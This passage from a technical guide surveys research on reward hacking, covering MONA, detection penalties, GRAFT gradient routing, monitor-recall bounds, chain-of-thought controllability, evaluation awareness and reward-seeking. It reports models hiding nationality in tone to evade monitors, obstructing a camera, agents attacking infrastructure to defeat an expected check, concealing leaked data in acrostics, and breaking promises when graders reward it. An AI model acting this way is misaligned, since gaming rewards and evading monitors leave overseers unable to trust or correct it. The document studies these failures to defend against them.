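Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only those whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

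Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer gives 0.9 to any set of correct tests, and the program earns a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passes. If the tests are thorough, the program passes half of them and the total reward is 1.4. If they are trivial, it passes them all and the total is 1.9, so ordinary training reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer either kind unless the overseer's approval takes thoroughness into account.

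Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The overseer, another language model, checked whether the tests were valid and correct but not how much they covered. The ordinarily trained agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them easy to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on held-out tests. This held over ten repetitions of each method. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, and they suspect this affected learning in subtle ways.

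In their second environment, an agent rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised it. The agent had encoded the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, which was neutral for a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, but raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances.

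The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results. It had the same supervision as the ordinary agent. The monitor's penalty did not cause the ordinary agent to hide the nationality in its wording, however. The agent still did this in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

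The third environment is a small grid with two blocks, in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a block going in, but the agent can obstruct the camera and push in both. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The intended solution yields 0.90 if it takes 10 steps, and the hack yields 1.75 if it takes 25. An agent that optimised over a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera, but the fully myopic agent did not. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without the hack.

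The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing it by having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and scoring the result. The agent then learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. The requirement rules out several popular ways of generating step rewards automatically, because they estimate a step's value from the outcomes of its continuations.

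MONA has no effect on a hack that fits into one step. In the programming environment, the agent could still have written a program that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. MONA also changes nothing in ordinary training on mathematics questions, where the whole response counts as a single action. A designer who uses MONA with agents has to choose steps small enough to judge accurately.

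An agent trained with MONA also can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and an overseer would probably have rated poorly. Giving up such moves would only make the agent play worse, because the reward in Go is exact. In the loan task, where the reward was flawed, MONA gave up exactly the performance that the hack had gained. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

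### Penalising hacks that a monitor detects

The most obvious use of better monitoring is to subtract reward whenever the monitor finds a violation. Whether this discourages violations depends on what they gain. Let $g$ be the extra reward from a violation, $c$ the penalty and $d$ the chance of detection. If the agent keeps the gain even when the monitor catches it, a violation pays on average whenever

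$$g-cd>0,\quad\text{or}\quad d<\frac{g}{c}.$$

If a violation adds 1 to the reward and detection subtracts 5, violating increases expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10% detection, the average net gain is 0.5 per violation.

False alarms raise the threshold. If the monitor also flags a fraction $f$ of honest runs, a violation has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever $d<f+g/c$. With 5% false alarms, the threshold in the example rises to 25%. No penalty is large enough to discourage a violation that the monitor flags no more often than honest work.

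The gain from hacking also varies between tasks. If passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and the agent can pass honestly 90% of the time, a hack that always passes gains only 0.1 on average and is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 2%. On an impossible task, the same hack gains the full 1. Impossible tasks therefore encourage hacking the most, which is another reason to repair or remove them first.

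*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can teach an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles. The agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a rule still increases its expected reward, the agent gains more from learning when the rule goes unenforced than from learning what the rule is for. Further training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor.

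An average detection rate can hide this danger. Suppose that 90% of an agent's hacks are of a type that the monitor always catches and 10% are of a type that it never catches. The penalty seems large enough because hacks lose 3.5 on average, but the undetectable type still earns 1 every time. Training therefore removes the common type and reinforces the rare one, and the detection rate falls from 90% to zero.

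The same incentives can affect reasoning that no grader reads. If an agent gets more reward when it concludes that a rule covers only normal cases than when it concludes that the rule applies, training reinforces the convenient conclusion. Baum calls this motivated reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found similar excuses in its agents. Some called the tests "the source of truth" or treated a prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". The experiment can't establish that training rewards produced these excuses.

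Training an agent separately to follow safety rules may not prevent reward hacking. Baum points out that an agent that can tell this training from its ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during the safety training. An evaluator who asks the agent about safety rules, or tests it in settings that resemble the safety training, would then get reassuring results that don't carry over to its ordinary tasks.

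When detection is imperfect, economists suggest making penalties large enough that inspections can be rare. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, note that a developer can penalize an AI agent without the limit that wealth places on fines for people. They find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited.

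GRPO makes it harder to deter reward hacking with penalties, because it rescales rewards within each group. In a group of 16, a response's advantage can't fall below −3.87, however large the penalty. Suppose four responses hack successfully, 12 fail without hacking, and an audit has a 1% chance of catching each hack. If the audit catches none, each hack gets an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over all audit outcomes, a hack's advantage is still about +1.6, so training reinforces hacking even with an unlimited penalty.

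Gans and Holden recommend making violations less profitable or concealment harder when agents can erase the evidence. One way to make violations less profitable is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the agent earns 0.6 for such a report, a hack worth 1 gains it only 0.4 more, and the threshold at a penalty of 5 falls from 20% to 8%. The reward has to depend on a check that the task is impossible, because otherwise the agent would do best to give up on every task it expects to solve less than 60% of the time.

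Gans and Holden apply their analysis to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. They expected a check on how they had got the answers, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents changed their behaviour because they expected oversight, but much of the change was an effort to conceal what they had done.

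### Confining what hacks teach to removable parameters

A developer could instead leave flagged attempts out of training. This removes the direct reward for detected hacks, but undetected hacks are still rewarded. Filtering can also fail in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from fixed examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models pick up from the model that writes their training examples. For two of these traits, they found small sets of prompts that mattered. Having a different model write the responses to those prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

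Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, keep the flagged attempts and control where the model stores what it learns from them. Their method, GRAFT, builds on gradient routing, a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced for confining chosen capabilities to chosen parts of a network. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Training then works as follows:

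1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on, and a monitor flags the hacks it can detect.
2. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double strength.
4. In a separate "anchor" environment without loopholes, the model practises with only the retain adapter switched on, and only that adapter learns.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

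The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by switching from hacks the monitor detects to hacks it misses. Without the double strength in step 3, training would reinforce detected hacks more weakly than undetected ones, and the monitor would in effect penalize the hacks it detects.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the group average that GRPO subtracts. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks that earn 1, a correct solution that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so before rescaling the two unflagged attempts would score +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter's training signal would be mostly negative. Averaging only the unflagged attempts gives 0.5, so they score +0.5 and −0.5.

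The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98. The model submits both a solution and the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number must appear once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. To make the model explore these hacks, the researchers had first fine-tuned it on examples that made it hack 4.7% of the time. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

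With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped writing always-passing tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacks. In a shorter account of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting hacks.

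With GRAFT, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it used hacks of any type in 1.6% of attempts. Its success on a version of the puzzle without loopholes was roughly 16 percentage points above the starting model's, or 19 by the appendix's figures. Keeping both adapters but ignoring the monitor gave similar success and left hacking at about 22%, so the routing was what reduced the hacking. The anchor environment had little effect here.

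The method did not depend on recognising every hack. In one of six toy environments, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned 1 for the right answer and a bonus of 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Under GRAFT, it did not learn which words the monitor would miss, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed both the hacks the monitor caught and those it missed. In these environments, the researchers did apply a penalty during step 4, because good anchor tasks were hard to build for such a weak model.

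Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why undetected hacks might disappear too. First, a model that already earns the reward through a detectable hack gains little from finding another. This fits the results from the number puzzle, where other hacks never became common. Second, the forget adapter may make undetected hacks so likely that they cause only small further updates. Third, the adapter may already contain the relevant features, so that it absorbs most of each update. They have little evidence for the last two.

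A larger experiment tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the hacked sessions. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% and one trained without routing on 80%. With only 99 tasks, the GRAFT model's true rate could still be as high as 3%. Without the prompt, most of the models rarely cheated, and the one trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model did. Each method had one training run.

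GRAFT fails when the model hacks on every attempt, because the retain adapter has no honest solutions to learn from. In one sorting task, the model could not distinguish the prompts that allowed the hack, so it tried the hack everywhere and never learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile again. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. If the forget adapter learns something too specific to the detected hacks, undetected hacks may remain.

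In one comparison, closing the loopholes on half of the number puzzles helped more than the choice of method. Every method then solved about the same share of problems, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training and removes it afterwards. The instruction often permits the hack, so that the model associates hacking with having permission.

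The reinforcement learning experiments used only simple rules as monitors and single-turn tasks. Monitors in real training are often language models, whose mistakes are less regular. Ward and colleagues also chose environments in which penalties fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT is promising for a developer with an unreliable monitor, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model with long tasks.

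Other researchers are developing different forms of isolation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can switch off. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before training, developers give the model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking, so that flawed rewards reinforce this motive instead of a more dangerous one. Developers would then try to neutralise the harmless motive when they use the model.

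### Measuring which pressures make a trait more common

Choosing between these options is easier if the developer knows which part of training makes hacking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope measurements will let people test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

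A simplified model of training illustrates what such a measurement can reveal. If each response becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the share $p$ of responses with a trait changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the trait. Suppose hacks earn 0.9 and other responses 0.4. The rate is 0.045 when 10% of responses hack, but only 0.005 when 1% do. A developer who watches only the frequency would see almost nothing at first, while the difference of 0.5 in reward is there from the beginning.

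Developers can also break the difference down by source. Suppose the task contributes +0.5 to the pressure, and a monitor catches 30% of hacks and subtracts 1 each time. The penalty then contributes −0.3, which leaves a net pressure of +0.2, so hacking still grows. The developer can see that stopping it would take a larger penalty or a better monitor. Breaking the pressure down by type of hack would also reveal which types the monitor misses, because the penalty would contribute nothing for them.

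To check whether GRPO is reinforcing a trait, the developer should compare rewards within each group of responses to the same question, because averages over a whole batch can mislead. Suppose that responses to easy questions earn 0.9 and responses to hard ones earn 0.1, whether or not they have the trait, but that 80% of responses to easy questions have it and only 20% of responses to hard ones do. If the batch has equal numbers of responses to easy and hard questions, those with the trait earn 0.74 on average and the others earn 0.26. GRPO compares only responses to the same question, where the difference is zero, so it puts no direct pressure on the trait.

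This simple model leaves out how a habit learned on one task spreads to others. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours explicit reasoning about the reward over habits that earn reward without it. In that model, more varied training makes such reasoning more likely to prevail, even if it starts out very rare, because reasoning about what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, while a habit suited to one environment gains nothing in the others. If real training behaves this way, adding environments could strengthen reward-seeking even when each one looks harmless.

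### What to try first and what to log

Repairing the training environment comes first because no other option makes the reward a better measure of the task. Impossible tasks deserve attention before the others. If any have to stay, the model should get credit for reporting that they are impossible, once its report has been checked.

For agents that work over many steps, the next thing to consider is limiting how far back later rewards can reinforce earlier actions, as MONA does. The advice against using MONA predates the Hugging Face incident, and that incident strengthens the case for testing MONA on long tasks.

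Penalties are reasonable when an exact program can detect the violation and the model has no similar alternative, as with changes to a protected file. When the monitor misses whole types of hack, isolation is the better method to try, though a developer should first compare it with a penalty on a small model. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. At least one more monitor should stay out of training.

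| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward and a held-out score for the same responses | The reward rises while the held-out score stalls or falls |
| Flags for each type of hack | One type vanishes but the reward stays high |
| Rewards with and without a trait, within each group | A rare unwanted trait earns more than the alternatives |
| Share of groups in which every response hacks | The share rises, leaving no honest attempts to reinforce |
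| Hack rate with and without the removable parameters | Hacking remains after their removal |
| A hand-checked sample of unflagged, highly rewarded responses | The sample contains any hacks |

A small hand-checked sample can catch a failure like the one in the number puzzle. If 26% of responses contain a hack that the monitor misses, a random sample of ten has a 95% chance of including at least one such response. Catching rarer hacks requires a much larger sample.

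## Testing whether an improvement is real

Training can raise evaluability scores without making the system easier to evaluate, so these scores need checking as much as rewards do. A hint may lose its effect on the model, which makes a monitor's job look easier. The judge may give higher scores to a new style of reasoning that contains no more information. The model may learn to shape its reasoning for a reader, or it may be open only when the input resembles a graded test.

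### Bounds on what a monitor catches

A monitor gets the maximum intervention score, TPR_mc, once it flags as many hinted answers as the hint must have caused, whether or not it flagged the right ones.

In the earlier example, the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, and the monitor flags 48 of the 80. The hint caused at least 60 of the 80 answers. If it caused exactly 60, the monitor caught between 47% and 80% of them. The figure is 80% if all 48 flags fall on those 60 answers. It is 47% if 20 of the flags fall on the 20 answers that the model would have given anyway, because only 28 flags then fall on the 60.

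Fu and colleagues turn this reasoning into general bounds. They define causal recall, $r_c$, as the monitor's detection rate for answers that the model would not have given without the hint. Let $q$ be the share of hinted answers that the hint caused in this sense. The monitor flags a fraction TPR of all hinted answers, and flags on answers that the hint did not cause can account for at most $1-q$ of that. Therefore

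$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-(1-q)}{q} \le r_c \le \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{q}.$$

A larger $q$ raises the left side and lowers the right side, so the range is widest at the smallest possible $q$, which is $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$. Substituting it gives

$$\max\left(0, \frac{\mathrm{TPR}+R-1}{R}\right) \le r_c \le \min\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{R}\right).$$

The upper bound is TPR_mc. With $p_1=0.8$, $p_0=0.2$ and TPR = 0.6, causal recall lies between 0.47 and 0.80. The bounds require the two groups of runs to differ only in the hint, and they still hold if the hint sometimes changes the model's answer away from the hinted one.

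More runs make the estimate of each bound more precise but do not narrow the gap between them. Unless one of the bounds reaches 0 or 1, the gap is $p_0/(p_1-p_0)$, or 0.33 in the example. A designer can narrow it by choosing hints that point to answers the model rarely gives without the hint. If $p_0$ were 0.05, the gap would be 0.07, and if $p_0$ were 0, the bounds would meet.

The formulas also show how training can raise TPR_mc without improving detection. Suppose that, after training, the model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs without the hint, while everything else stays the same. The monitor still flags 48 of 80 answers, but $R$ falls to 0.5, so the upper bound rises from 0.80 to 1 and the lower bound falls from 0.47 to 0.20.

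Fu and colleagues found a real case in which the bounds moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by on-policy self-distillation and tested it on logic problems with a suggested answer, using GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. The score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points, which a designer who computed only that score would have reported as a large improvement, but the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

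Even when both bounds rise, causal recall may have fallen. For example, if the range moved from 0.47–0.80 to 0.55–0.90, recall could have dropped from 0.75 to 0.60. Leaving sampling error aside, a gain is certain only when the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound. Fu and colleagues' average scores pass this test in 14 of the 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, three of them by less than half a point. These scores also include the true negative rate, so some of the confirmed gains may come from fewer false alarms.

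A fair comparison also uses the same problems before and after training, because training can change which hints work. Fu and colleagues kept only the problems on which the hint made the model give the target answer more often, both before and after training.

OpenAI researchers Guan, Xie and Baker independently derived equivalent bounds and published them on 20 October 2026, six days after Fu and colleagues released code for the lower bound.

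### Dependence on the judge

The measured size of an improvement can depend heavily on the monitor used. In Fu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised Mistral Small's score by 9 points with one held-out monitor, 20 with another and 31 with a third. All three showed an improvement, but a paper that used only one of them could have reported a small gain or a large one.

Several monitors can still make the same mistake, so somebody has to read the cases behind a change in score. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, whose actions and final answers were easier to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Five tests had especially large gains, but OpenAI counted only two of them as clear improvements. In those two, Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them.

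In another of the five tests, the models had a secret task of leaking confidential quarterly figures while writing a conference summary. Both leaked the figures, but GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics, image metadata and captions, while Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra's score was higher because it was worse at hiding the leak, and OpenAI found no sign that it had meant to hide less. In a fourth test, the difference came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed for the older model. In the fifth, the monitor raised more false alarms about the older model's honest work.

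Length can distort a score in either direction. Longer reasoning often gets higher ratings, so *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes a model rewarded for length alone. Some measures of legibility favour short reasoning instead. Roytburg and colleagues use the reciprocal of the number of tokens as one measure, so halving the length doubles the score whatever the model leaves out. They also test whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning, and deleting useful steps is less likely to raise that score.

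If people will read the output, the test should include human readers. OpenAI's timed experiment with contractors is a good model for testing written solutions, because it measured whether readers judged the solutions correctly rather than how clear they found them.

### Judged importance and measured importance

A reader who understands every step of a chain of thought may still not know which steps determined the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges' opinions with a direct measurement. They define the importance of a step as its advantage,

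$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer from the text so far, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability once it has added the step. To estimate these probabilities, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible error. The first, about the problem's set-up, did not change the probability of the final answer. The second, about the coordinates of point A, led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

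Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test set qualified. Language models that judged importance from the text did better than chance, but the best score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training helped mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers looked at the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models rated most important. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. In responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, compared with a maximum of 72%. Important steps may be easier to identify in wrong responses partly because the model often produces the wrong answer suddenly at the end,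 where a judge can guess that something important happened.

These results come from small models solving mathematics problems, and they do not show that monitoring fails. A monitor can recognise a plan to cheat without knowing which sentence determined the outcome. A step with no advantage may also be logically necessary, if the model was certain to work it out anyway. The study is stronger evidence against trusting judges to identify the decisive step, and against rewarding individual steps based on their judgments.

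Another experiment is relevant to training models to acknowledge hints. A small model judged 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue suggesting a verdict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that changed the likely answer much. With the cue, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. In the other 85%, no step had much effect on the likely answer, even if it mentioned the cue. A score that counts acknowledgements would give full credit to a mention the model wrote after its verdict was settled.

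Designers can check a judge by resampling a few responses in the same way. This takes too much computation for routine use, since a response with 100 steps needs about 5,000 continuations.

### Control over the reasoning

A model that can change its reasoning on request may also be able to change it to satisfy a monitor. OpenAI measures this ability, called controllability, with a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning chains that follow the instruction.

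The first results were reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported control scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models. The models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning increased their control only slightly.

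GPT-6 Astra was an exception to this pattern. OpenAI found that it followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that grading the reasoning did not cause this increase, and does not attribute it to changes in architecture. The increase coincided with improvement at solving problems without any written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the next generation of models, so Astra's figures should not be used for them.

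In one example, Astra solved a physics problem correctly while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. In another, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question required recalling a fact, so this doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can't yet use unrelated text to conceal reasoning that a task requires.

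The tests are a proxy, because following an instruction about capital letters is not the same as choosing to deceive a monitor. Low controllability also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative. But when controllability is high, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that the model behaved well, especially on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

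A designer who trains a model's reasoning should therefore measure controllability before and after training, and compare reasoning of equal length. Short reasoning is easier to control, so a method that shortens it would otherwise seem to have improved controllability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes such a check on science questions after compressed reasoning had been repaired. The researchers found no meaningful increase in controllability once they accounted for length.

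### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. Another model then compared each replay with the original run and tried to pick the original. It mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

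Astra took 53% fewer actions with serious signs of misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation, but its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it. Astra still took about 57% fewer of these actions, so awareness stated in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

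Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

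How often a model mentions a test also depends on how much of its thinking it writes down. Training that makes written reasoning less informative can lower the measured rate of test awareness without changing what the model recognises. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both whether models tend to distinguish tests from deployment and whether they can. A low rate of mentions is more reassuring if the model also can't tell them apart when asked.

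A control policy can adapt to a test without recognising that it is being tested. Testing EvA-RL with new starting states and altered dynamics would show whether its predictions depend on the fixed test states and shared dynamics used in most of its experiments.

### Reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is the tendency to represent a grader and act on beliefs about what it rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which can occur without any idea of a grader, as when a model learns to skip difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly for as long as it believes the grader rewards that. If it discloses its shortcuts only because it expects a reward for disclosure, a good test score is weak evidence of what it will do once the grader is gone.

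When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. The study is a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. Its method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
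2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The result is the grader gap,

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is the behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. If a model uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs when the grader prefers them, and in 30% when only the users do, the gap is 40 points. Documents about the grader alone would leave the result ambiguous, because the model might infer that users share the grader's taste.

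*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* avoids stating the preferences in the prompt because models can treat such statements as a test. In one transcript in the full paper, a model chooses to side with the users because it predicts that graders will reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. On three coding style choices, the grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps between other parties stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

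The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

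Anyone who tested only the late version that believed in an honest grader would have found it the most trustworthy of the four. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which party each model favoured. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less deeply.

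The findings describe unreleased versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks, and how much the gap grew varied between tests. Fine-tuning on either set of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break fewer promises, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

The researchers point out that the method can measure tendencies other than reward-seeking. For example, a developer could take two copies of a model trained to confess its shortcuts, and make one believe that graders reward confessions and the other believe that they reward silence. If the second copy confessed far less often, the original model's high confession rate would be poor evidence of how it behaves when it expects no reward for honesty.

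### A validation protocol

The designer should choose the held-out material before training and not use it in the reward or to choose a checkpoint. A monitor used to select the best of 20 training runs is no longer an independent test. The designer should also run each method and its baseline with several random seeds and, where possible, the same computing budget.

| Aim | Hold out | Baselines | Report |
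|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable returns | Starting states and a deployment setting with altered dynamics | The same predictor trained on an ordinary policy | Prediction error and true return |
| Checkable solutions | Human readers and persuasive wrong solutions | A correctness-only model stopped at the same accuracy | Readers' accuracy on right and wrong solutions, and time taken |
| Informative reasoning | Monitors from several developers and some types of intervention | Training on the task reward alone, and with an added reward for length | TPR, TNR, both recall bounds and results at equal length |
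| Honest self-reports | Types of misbehaviour absent from training | The same model without report training | Confession rates in runs with and without misbehaviour |

For language models, the report should also include controllability and the rate of evaluation awareness before and after training, and any change in task performance. If the score has risen, someone who doesn't know which model produced which output should read a random sample of the cases where the two models' results differ. If the gain disappears with a held-out monitor or at equal length, the designer should report that next to the original score.
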